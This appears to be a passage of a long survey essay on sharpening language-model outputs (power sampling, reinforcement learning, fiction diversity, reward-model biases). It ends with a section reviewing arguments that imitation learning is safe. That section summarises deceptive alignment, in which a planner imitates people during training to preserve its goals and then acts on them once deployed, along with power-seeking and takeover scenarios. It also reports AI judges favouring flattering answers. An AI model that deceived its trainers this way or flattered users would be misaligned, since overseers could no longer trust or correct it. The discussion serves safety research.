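Power sampling also kept its answers varied. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, GRPO's pass@k levelled off as k grew. Power sampling scored higher than GRPO at every k above 1 and matched the base model at the largest k.

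### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Karan and Du ran the comparison because of a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. One view is that it teaches a model almost nothing new and mainly shifts probability towards solutions the base model already favours. Their measurements fit this view. When they scored GRPO's answers with the base model, the answers clustered tightly where the base model's probabilities were highest.

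Tomihari and Sato review the earlier evidence. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models often beat their base models when each gets a few attempts, but that the base models can overtake them when each gets many. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), however, found that models trained for much longer could beat their base models even with many attempts. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that mathematical reasoning improved even with rewards that had little or no connection to the right answer, so the training may have been drawing out habits the model already had.

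A high pass@k means that a base model can produce a solution, but that doesn't help a person who can't check a thousand attempts. Reinforcement learning that makes the solution appear on the first attempt is useful, whether or not it adds a new ability.

Reinforcement learning is not sharpening in the strict sense of raising p to a power. Raising p to a power never changes which of two texts is more probable, but rewarding correct answers can. Suppose a model gives a correct solution a probability of 0.1% and a wrong one 99.9%. The power distribution with α = 4 lowers the correct solution's probability to about one in a trillion. If the correct solution instead gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, the reward formula p · exp(r/β) with β = 0.1 raises the correct solution's probability to about 96%. The chess network that learned from the results of its own games improved in this way,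 by promoting winning moves it had ranked second.

The two coincide only if the reward is the model's own log-probability. GRPO's answers also have high probability under the base model, which suggests that correct solutions were already fairly likely for these models and problems.

### Samplers that miss their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (October 2026) argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that power samplers work for a different reason from the one their designers gave. They concluded that the samplers don't reach the power distribution with any realistic amount of computation, and instead behave as a search for probable texts.

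The trouble is that two versions of a long passage often differ by tens of nats, and each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. If rewrites came from the model at temperature 1, a version 10 nats less probable would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of acceptance at α = 2 and practically none at α = 4, so the algorithm would almost always keep the more probable version at either setting. Talwar and colleagues ran Metropolis–Hastings for 400 steps and found that, as α increased, it came to resemble simple hill climbing, which accepts a version when it is more probable.

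They found similar behaviour in other samplers. Ji and colleagues' method averages over several continuations, but the most probable one dominates the average. Power-SMC (Azizi and colleagues, 2026) generates many responses in parallel and periodically duplicates those that the power distribution favours and drops others. In one run with 64 responses, the weight had concentrated on about eight of them within 64 tokens, and by the end all 64 descended from six different beginnings.

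If these samplers are really searching, a plain search should perform as well. Talwar and colleagues built a search that generates 16 responses at low temperature. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable responses and copies them to get back to 16. They also tested best-of-N, scoring each response by the model's own log-probability. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

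| Method | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 39.0% | 73.1% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% |
| Best-of-N, by total log-probability | 62.6% | 75.9% |
| Best-of-N, by average log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% |
| Search with copying every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 76.9% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Trained to match the power distribution | – | 78.4% |

The search came within a point of Power-SMC on both models. The table omits Karan and Du's sampler, so the case against it rests on how it behaved rather than on a direct comparison of accuracy. The base model's plain score is about 11 points lower than in Karan and Du's experiment, possibly because Talwar and colleagues cut responses off at about half the length.

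The last row tests the power distribution itself as a target. The researchers trained a copy of the model to imitate this distribution instead of sampling from it, using the original model's log-probability as the reward. They increased α in stages from 1.5 to 4 and could track during training how much closer the copy was getting to the target.

This failed for the base model. The copy collapsed into very short answers, so the table has no score for it. The power distribution favours such answers for the same reason that exact search favoured empty translations. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability to one short answer and spreads the other 99% evenly over a million worked solutions. At α = 2, the short answer's share rises from 1% to 99%. The earlier samplers avoided this because they never got close enough to the power distribution. The instruct version avoids it because it was tuned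 on complete answers and so rarely gives such short ones.

On that version, matching the target gave the best score on both benchmarks. Its 41.0% on GPQA beat best-of-N's 36.5% by only about nine questions. On Phi-3.5-mini, it scored 43.6% on MATH500, below Power-SMC's 46.6%.

Faithful sharpening also changed how varied the answers were. In the instruct version of Qwen, pass@k fell as α rose, as expected when a distribution narrows. At α = 1.5, however, the trained copy solved more problems than the original model when both had many attempts. Mild sharpening may prevent some mistakes while leaving enough variety for some attempts to use an unusual approach. In Karan and Du's experiment, answers may have stayed varied at α = 4 because the sampler did not fully reach its target.

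### When probable solutions are correct

Whichever way a decoder finds probable solutions, they help only if they tend to be correct. Tomihari and Sato give the exact condition. If r(x) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, then

rate of change of accuracy as α rises = Cov(r(x), log p(x))

The covariance is taken over solutions drawn from the power distribution at the current α. It is positive when correct solutions are on average more probable than incorrect ones, and negative when they are less probable.

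The formula explains both examples of shared misconceptions. In the example where 60% of answers shared a falsehood, the covariance is negative from the start. In the example where 35% shared one and the other mistakes were scattered, the covariance starts positive and turns negative once sharpening has removed most of the scattered mistakes.

As a control, Tomihari and Sato ran power sampling on a model with random weights. The sampler found more probable texts, as expected, but the model still got every problem wrong. They also constructed artificial rewards and found that the gain from sharpening grew roughly in line with the covariance.

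On MATH500, the covariance is clearly favourable. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it samples one answer, and when it samples four and the one with the highest average log-probability is kept.

| Sampling | Single answer | Most probable of four |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50.8% | 68.0% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Power sampling | 71.4% | 74.2% |

Sampling four answers at low temperature and keeping the most probable one beats taking a single answer from power sampling, and uses fewer than half as many tokens. This supports Talwar and colleagues' conclusion that most of the benefit comes from selection. But single answers at low temperature had a slightly higher average log-probability than those from power sampling, and fewer of them were correct, so the average probability of a text doesn't fully explain the benefit.

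The ranking score also matters because total log-probability, unlike the average, favours short answers. For the base model in Talwar and colleagues' table, choosing by total scored 4.6 points lower than choosing by average and did no better than a single low-temperature answer.

A developer can also do the sampling once, during training. Tomihari and Sato drew power samples for 500 training problems and fine-tuned the model on them without checking whether the answers were correct. At temperature 0.25, the fine-tuned model got 72.2% right with a single answer, using the same compute as ordinary sampling.

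### Two ways to choose the exponent

Research that aims to match human text, rather than exceed it, has also led to the power distribution. Braverman and colleagues' exact correction for a model's rising entropy is a power distribution, and Ahmed and Singh note that their method would also produce one if it used the surprisal of the whole text.

Only the way of choosing the exponent differs. Braverman and colleagues pick the α that gives the lowest loss on human text. Under the power distribution, that loss is

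loss(α) = −α · (average of log p over human texts) + log Z

The derivative of log Z with respect to α is the average of log p over texts drawn from the power distribution. The loss is therefore lowest when

average of log p over generated texts = average of log p over human texts

At this exponent, the decoder's text has the same average log-probability under the original model as human text. To get the most correct answers, one would instead keep raising α until the covariance between correctness and log-probability reaches zero.

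Matching real data and guessing correctly can require very different exponents. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but a model gives heads a probability of only 60%. Because the flips are independent, raising the probabilities of whole sequences to a power has the same effect as raising those of single flips. An exponent of 2.09 turns 60% into 70%, so the model's sequences have the same distribution as the real ones. If this corrected model is used to guess the next flip, it is right 58% of the time. As the exponent grows without limit, the model always predicts heads and is right 70% of the time, but its sequences no longer resemble the real coin's because they contain no tails.

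The exponent that best fits human text depends on the model. A model that imitated human text perfectly would need an exponent of 1, and base models need a somewhat higher one. Cao and colleagues found some of the largest instruction-tuned models too predictable, so those would need an exponent below 1. The largest α that Ahmed and Singh had to use was 0.2, which would correspond to an exponent of 1.2 if it carried over to whole texts. In Karan and Du's mathematics tests, accuracy was highest at an exponent of 4 and changed little above 2.

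These numbers come from different models and methods, so they give only a rough idea of the distance. Still, a little sharpening can make a base model both more human-like and more accurate, but further sharpening makes it less human-like. Even the best-fitting exponent guarantees a match with human text only in average surprisal.

### Uneven information in correct solutions

Choosing the most confident solution stops working for some models that have already learned to reason at length. Qwen3-8B, one such model, averaged 67% on the 2025 AIME. When researchers sampled five solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest confidence, accuracy fell to 60%. They had more success choosing solutions by how the model's uncertainty changed from start to finish.

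In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) started from the hypothesis that people spread information evenly when they communicate, and expected information to be spread evenly in good solutions too. They split each solution into steps at the blank lines and averaged the conditional entropy of the tokens in each step. They measured the solution's unevenness by the variance of these averages.

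The result was the opposite of what they expected. With Qwen3-8B on the AIME, picking the most uneven solution gave 72.2% accuracy and picking the most even one gave 64.4%, compared with an average of 67.3%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain over the average is between one and two problems. The most uneven solutions also beat the average on two other benchmarks by 1.6 and 2.3 points.

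*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), a longer study by the same researchers, added a measure of how smoothly entropy changes from one step to the next. It counts sudden jumps, where the change in entropy is more than three standard deviations from the average change. The study tested three models on four mathematics benchmarks. In ten of the 12 combinations, the solution with the fewest jumps was right more often than the one with the most, and the other two were ties.

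The finding about overall unevenness held up less well. The most uneven solution beat the most even one in only seven of the 12 combinations, including all four for one model but just one for another. Results were more consistent outside mathematics, where uneven solutions won all six comparisons on GPQA and two sets of LSAT questions.

The averaged curves help explain how entropy can be both smooth and uneven in correct solutions. It rises and falls at first while the model explores, then declines steadily almost to zero as the answer becomes clear. This decline has high variance but no sudden jumps. In incorrect solutions, entropy stays flat and noisy, with occasional spikes. Guo and colleagues likewise found that wrong answers tend to contain more total entropy.

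Gwak and colleagues attribute the contrast with human communication to a difference in purpose, since a speaker has to keep a listener from falling behind and a model working out a problem has no listener. The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the hypothesis describes how people explain things to others. A mathematician's rough notes might also begin with uncertain attempts and end in routine steps. In practice, a decoder that holds entropy at a constant human-like level could interfere with a solution that is converging on its answer.

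### The proofs of autumn 2026

All these experiments use problems that people have already solved, but in autumn 2026, AI systems solved problems that human experts had failed to solve for years. *Why would you ruin your career?* (*Live Science*, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

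In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026), the startup's system found the proof on the third day of a run.

Systems that began by predicting human text can therefore do mathematics that no human expert had managed. This goes further than transcendence in chess, where some of the players would have made the model's best moves. But decoding alone doesn't explain these results. Developers train leading reasoning models with rewards for answers that pass automatic checks, and the Navier–Stokes result also took a search by thousands of agents. Both proofs passed a computer check of every step, which a false proof would fail no matter how much probability the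 model assigned to it.

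## Fiction and the choice between human style and rated quality

Programs can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a short story is good, so researchers ask readers which of two passages they prefer, and readers often disagree. Variety also matters more in fiction than in mathematics, because a correct proof is just as useful when a model produces it again, but readers want a story they haven't just read.

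### Expert writers against models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared 28 writers with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nearly all the writers had a Master of Fine Arts from a leading American writing programme or were studying for one. Each passage was up to 450 words long and imitated the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Writers and models received the same instructions: 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of what the passage should contain. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no deadline.

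For a second test, the researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of a different living author. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained each copy to turn the summaries back into its author's words. They left out the passages that the copies would have to write in the test, though GPT-4o's original training data may have included them.

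Readers then compared a human passage with a machine passage without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better written passage, and in another the one closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the machine passages.

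| Model and readers | Quality: odds ratio | Chose machine | Style: odds ratio | Chose machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, experts | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted, general readers | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, experts | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned, general readers | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

The paper's odds ratios look more dramatic than its percentages because it divides the odds of choosing the machine passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds. When readers choose the machine passage 74% of the time, the odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and the odds ratio is about 8.

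The experts clearly preferred human writing to that of the prompted models, but fine-tuning reversed their preference. Their new preference on quality was modest, with a confidence interval from about 52% to 63%.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, decided each comparison by majority vote among three experts or five general readers from a pool of 131. The experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of the prompted comparisons and the machine passage in 62.2% of the fine-tuned ones. General readers preferred the machine passage in 56.0% of the prompted comparisons and 68.9% of the fine-tuned ones. Majority votes tend to exaggerate a lean among individual readers, which explains why the experts' figures are further from 50% than in the earlier paper. The writers, authors and agreement scores for experts match those of the earlier paper, so these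 figures are a second count of much the same evidence, not a replication.

The readers also had to explain their choices. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. Experts discussed narrative voice and imagery, quoted lines, and sometimes independently identified the same flaw. Agreement on quality was moderate to substantial among experts but very low among general readers. The 70% in the table therefore averages very different tastes.

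### Better sources, closer imitation

Fine-tuning on an author's books is ordinary imitation, with the same next-token loss as the original training. It made the models' output more like human text, and both groups of readers liked the results better, so human style and rated quality increased together, at least in this experiment.

The prompted models had room to improve because developers had tuned them as chat assistants, and they wrote like chat assistants. Pangram, a program that detects machine text, flagged 97% of their passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted passage, the less likely experts were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, the contribution of clichés was too small to distinguish from zero.

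The models beat the writers the researchers had hired, but nobody compared them with the authors they had learned from because, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain, readers might have recognised the original passages or found them online. The result is therefore weaker than the transcendence seen in chess, since a model that writes somewhat less well than Marilynne Robinson may still write a better Robinson pastiche than a talented graduate student does. The gain came from choosing whom to imitate, and it was not limited to a few authors. Readers usually preferred the model's writing for quality with 28 of the 30 authors, and the difference was statistically significant for 21.

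The task also suited a good mimic, because the instructions supplied the content and a plot is unlikely to become incoherent within 450 words. The human writers had to imitate another author's voice, and might have done better with their own material. All the comparisons were blind, so they don't predict what people would choose if machine-written work were labeled as such.

Preference also isn't quite the same as literary merit. One of the writers, after learning that a machine had written a passage they preferred, admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having passed over something newer. Still, the result doesn't seem limited to this group. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred machine passages to human ones.

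### How ratings sharpen a model

Few people use a model fine-tuned on a single novelist's work. The typical chat assistant is trained on ratings, which can narrow its output even when the raters are careful.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame a habit they call typicality bias: raters prefer familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. (The name has nothing to do with the typical set.) Psychologists have long known that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The paper models the reward that a developer learns from such raters as

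r(x) = r_true(x) + α · log p(x)

Here r_true is the real quality of text x, p(x) is its probability under the base model, which stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the reward-tilting formula gives

p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp([r_true(x) + α · log p(x)]/β) = p(x)^γ · exp(r_true(x)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so tuning to biased ratings builds a power distribution into the model. When several texts are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and only the sharpening is left. Suppose a base model knows three equally funny jokes about coffee:

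| γ | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

The paper gives the example of a model that is asked five times for a joke about coffee and each time tells the same one, about a coffee that got mugged. Sharpening helped in mathematics because more probable solutions were more often correct. Here the possible jokes are equally good, so sharpening reduces variety without improving quality.

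To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters found the response with the higher base-model probability more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

Raters' preference for probable text seems well established, but it is less clear how much of the lost variety it explains. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and some of the "bias" may be a sensible preference for the clearer one. The estimate of α also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole text. For a 100-token response, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. Taken at face value, that would mean only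 mild sharpening, with γ about 1.06 at β = 0.1.

Training on ratings can narrow a model's output even when raters have no typicality bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a question on which 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. A perfect reward model gives the first answer a slightly higher reward, so a model that only maximises reward always gives that answer. A penalty for moving away from the base model, with strength β, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If the base model is evenly split, the tuned model gives the majority answer 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. If the base model already favoured that answer by 90 to 10, the tuned model gives it 93% of the time even at β = 0.1.

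Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They replace the penalty with a bonus for entropy, so that the ideal tuned model splits its answers 51 to 49 as the raters do. In tests on two small models, this brought the output 29% to 41% closer to the reward model's preferences, measured by KL divergence. Matching the raters' split is a sensible target for matters of taste but a poor one for questions of fact.

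### What reward models like

Developers can't have people rate every response, so they train a reward model to predict the ratings, but its preferences differ from people's in some ways. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They then compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with the majority view of three people.

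The reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases. They mostly agreed with people on list formatting but disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. AI judges chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it in about half.

Some of this probably starts as a slight bias in the training data. When only one of two responses used technical jargon, human raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and a reward model can turn such a small edge into a general rule. The disagreement fell to 32.5% after the reward model was retrained on examples in which the exaggerated answer loses. These were factual questions and opinions, not stories, but a model trained to write fiction with such a reward model would be rewarded for padding. Translation systems that overfit to a metric have the same problem.

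None of this makes preference tuning a mistake. GPT-3 had been around since 2020, as Xiao and colleagues point out, but worldwide excitement came only with ChatGPT, after RLHF had made models much easier to instruct. In the fiction experiment, general readers also preferred the prose of the prompted models, which were tuned assistants, to that of the hired writers.

The loss of variety also depends on the task and the stage of training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. In some families of models, most of the loss occurs before RLHF, when the model learns to imitate example responses.

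### How alike the outputs are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. A model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

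Looser sampling made the responses only slightly more varied. At temperature 2 with min-p, 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. A decoder can only draw on the probability that other answers still have after tuning.

The comparison with unrelated requests makes these numbers look worse than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, note that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. These numbers are still higher than that, but by much less than the original comparison implies.

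No one knows how varied human answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers but gave up because they suspected that most submissions came from language models.

In their own count, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 recent models compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may partly be imitating human writing faithfully. Comparing their metaphors with a sample of human ones would show how much of the figure is imitation.

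### Asking for five jokes

If tuning has pushed a model towards the most typical joke, a user can get more variety by asking for five jokes at once, because the most typical list of five jokes contains five different ones. Zhang and colleagues go further and ask for a distribution, with the prompt "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." They call this verbalized sampling, and argue that the most typical reply to such a request resembles the spread of answers in the base model. The method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. The numbers the model writes beside each joke are generated text, and may not match the probabilities it samples from.

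In a test with people, 30 raters per task judged how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Five at once | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Five with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the basic prompt lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, but that asking larger models to think step by step first avoided the drop. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on questions with many valid answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

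Rewording a single request can also make models repeat their most common idea less often. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most models would say, that idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 34%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

### One story and a thousand stories

A reward scores one text at a time, so it can't detect repetition across texts. Suppose a model can write ten different stories that readers would rate 7.0 and an eleventh that they would rate 7.1. A decoder that maximises the rating writes the eleventh story every time. Each reader who sees one story is slightly better off, but an editor who wants ten for an anthology gets ten copies. A blind comparison of two passages has the same limitation. Doshi and Hauser (2024), whose work Skobelev and colleagues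 cite, found that when people wrote with AI help, ratings of individual stories rose but the stories became more alike.

Language models overuse a few character names in fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. With ordinary prompts, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters on average, and two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. Elara and Elias appeared in all four languages. In French, 16.6% of the characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of the people in the birth register. Although novelists don't choose names at random from the register, they don't repeat a few names this often.

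Elara is a fine name in any single story, so even unbiased raters who see one story at a time would have no reason to object to it. Ratings aren't the only possible cause, though. The paper cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. That model may simply have imitated a very narrow set of examples.

Telling models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Banning each model's 20 most common names cut the repetition, but models then overused other names, such as Hemlock, which one model used 44 times. The share of English names found among real people fell from 52% to 20%.

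Mozo Quesada and colleagues propose a method that makes characters' names more varied by keeping count of those already used. The model writes the story with blanks for the names, then suggests five sets of names with probabilities. A program picks a set, avoiding names that have been common in earlier stories. The chance of two characters sharing a name fell to 0.4%, and the names stayed nearly as realistic as before, but the method used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. In a small blind test, readers found the new names more natural in six of the eight comparisons that had a winner, too few to establish a preference. The method doesn't vary plots, but the principle is more general, since a decoder needs a record of what is already in a collection to make it varied.

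Training on more human text is the other option. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the same kind of coincidence, the probability C that two independent responses to a prompt match. For a human distribution p and a model q, they prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

with the divergence measured in natural-log units. A model close enough to the human distribution must therefore have nearly human variety. The guarantee is loose when matches are rare. To hold the rate of shared names within one percentage point of the human rate, the divergence would have to be no more than 0.0001.

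Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. For three of the models, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples from real respondents, the typical match rate was within 10% of the human rate for every model and survey. On programming problems, two models' solutions were initially more varied than human programmers' and the other two models' were less varied. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

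Small training sets could increase repetition. The model that started nearest the human level on the surveys became much more repetitive, with matches at 2.2 times the human rate on one survey, before it recovered.

Survey answers and short programs differ greatly from fiction, but Chakrabarty and colleagues used the same training method on novelists' work. Each of their fine-tuned models might therefore vary its writing about as much as its novelist does, or it might produce much the same good paragraph every time. The test included only one passage from each model, so the readers' choices can't distinguish these possibilities.

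## What this means for making AI safe by imitation

A decoder that departs from human writing in fiction may produce a dull or repetitive story. An AI system that runs programs or manages money could do much more damage by departing from human behaviour, so some researchers see imitation as a safety measure. They argue that people very rarely do catastrophic things, so an AI that acts like a person should be about as safe as a person.

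### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument does not cover smaller harms. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did, so an AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator to be hard to tell apart from people, so a more advanced imitator should be less likely to behave this way.

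Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents trained to earn as much reward as possible over the long term. Such an agent might understand what its designers want and still do something else, because it chooses actions by how much reward they will bring. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict these agents without placing the same burden on imitators. Today's leading chat and reasoning models fall between the two, since their developers first train them to imitate text and then train them further with rewards.

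### A planner inside the model

Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer describe a planner that arises inside an imitator and takes over its behaviour. For example, a model that imitates someone planning a business must be able to plan, so it might use that ability for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan doesn't carry it out. If part of a model computes which emails would get a factory to build computers, nothing happens until something sends the emails. The model also only needs to simulate human planning, and people plan a bit lazily and don't take over the world to make sure they succeed.

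Krueger (2019) worries in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model imitating human decisions will probably learn only an approximation of the planning process behind them. For example, a person might plan only so far ahead, while the model learns to plan with no time limit. The model could then have an incentive to seek power even if the person had none. Krueger is unsure how much this matters and allows that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless.

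Cohen and Hutter answer that human behaviour looks nothing like optimal planning, so a model that planned optimally instead of imitating humans would fit the training data poorly, and training would correct it. This argument works well against a model that plans optimally everywhere, but less well against Krueger's example. Two planners with different time limits could make the same choices throughout the training data and differ only in a new situation, so the difference would not affect the loss and training could not correct it.

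In another scenario, known as deceptive alignment, the planner imitates people on purpose during training so that its goals survive, then acts on those goals once the model is in use. Cohen and Hutter think such a planner is unlikely to arise, because it would need to believe that its choices affect a lasting outside world, and nothing in its training has shown it such an effect. They also expect training to gradually remove it, because its only useful job would be to approve the output of whichever part of the network does the imitating, and that job doesn't need a planner. They admit this second argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and gets more complicated when the same parameters do several jobs.

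Their reply about fiction is simpler. Suppose someone asks an imitator to continue a story in which an AI conquers the world. The human author it imitates doesn't know how to conquer the world, so the story will describe a conquest without a plan that works. This assumes that the imitator writes only what the author could have written, even if it has learned more than the author knows.

### Predicting people and acting like them

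A model may well need to be more capable than the people it imitates. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer picks 53 and 61 and multiplies them to get 3,233. The product comes first on the page, so the model has to factor it to predict the primes. Factoring is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large.

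Human mistakes are another example. Yudkowsky compares a model that predicts them to an actress who portrays a person's mistakes without being as prone to making them. The training task therefore keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level.

One reply is that this argument concerns what a model must know, while safety depends on what it does. Whatever the actress knows, she still speaks the wrong line. A perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 writes each text as often as people do, which is why a perfect imitator in chess can't beat the best player it learned from. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post added that we can't infer what a real model, with limited capacity, will learn from the lowest possible loss.

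The reply fails when writers know something that isn't in the model's prompt. The person who wrote the list of products already knew the primes, but a user can give the model a product without knowing its factors. A perfect predictor would continue with the right factors, and could break some codes this way. Its output would look like the human list, but no person could have written it from the same prompt. The proof of the chess limit doesn't cover this case because it assumes the experts and the model see the same input.

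This gap makes misuse more dangerous, but it doesn't give the imitator a reason to seize power. It also makes the choice of decoder more important, because a decoder that selects for high scores can draw on knowledge that the model wouldn't use when imitating an ordinary person.

### Imitators that fall short of people

Real imitators will also be worse than people at some things, a problem that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examines in *Against mimicry* on Arbital. He writes that the appeal of a copycat AI is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out elaborate schemes to take over the world. But this guarantee holds only if the AI can match people exactly.

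Suppose a person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time, even though its owner wants it to stack them slowly. Its divergence from the person is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, if it always knocks them over, and infinite if it ever stacks them slowly, because the person never does that.

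The usual training loss for language models measures the divergence in the opposite direction, by penalising a model for giving low probability to what people did. That doesn't help here, because the robot can't reproduce the fast successes at all, so its penalty is infinite whatever it does. Christiano suggests maximising a score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. This is sensible, but it gives up the guarantee that made imitation attractive.

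In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that pure imitators lack the more basic ability to keep learning. A person who knows no linear algebra can study a textbook for months and then build on what they learned, because studying changes their brain. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so a pure imitator would have to reproduce the effects of those brain changes without updating its parameters.

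Byrnes proposes a thought experiment that nobody has run in practice. Developers would train a model on text without any trace of linear algebra, then put several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. The ideas build on one another, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. The model processes its prompt through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, and Byrnes thinks this allows too few steps to build the ideas from nothing. Writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to understand them from scratch too.

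A critic in the comments replied that good notes would help. What a model works out in its last layers can return to its first layers as written text, so a clear explanation could save it some work on the next step. The critic agreed that current models are bad at writing notes they can use, but suggested that reinforcement learning could teach them. Others hope to keep updating the model's parameters instead, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that this may be closer than many people assume.

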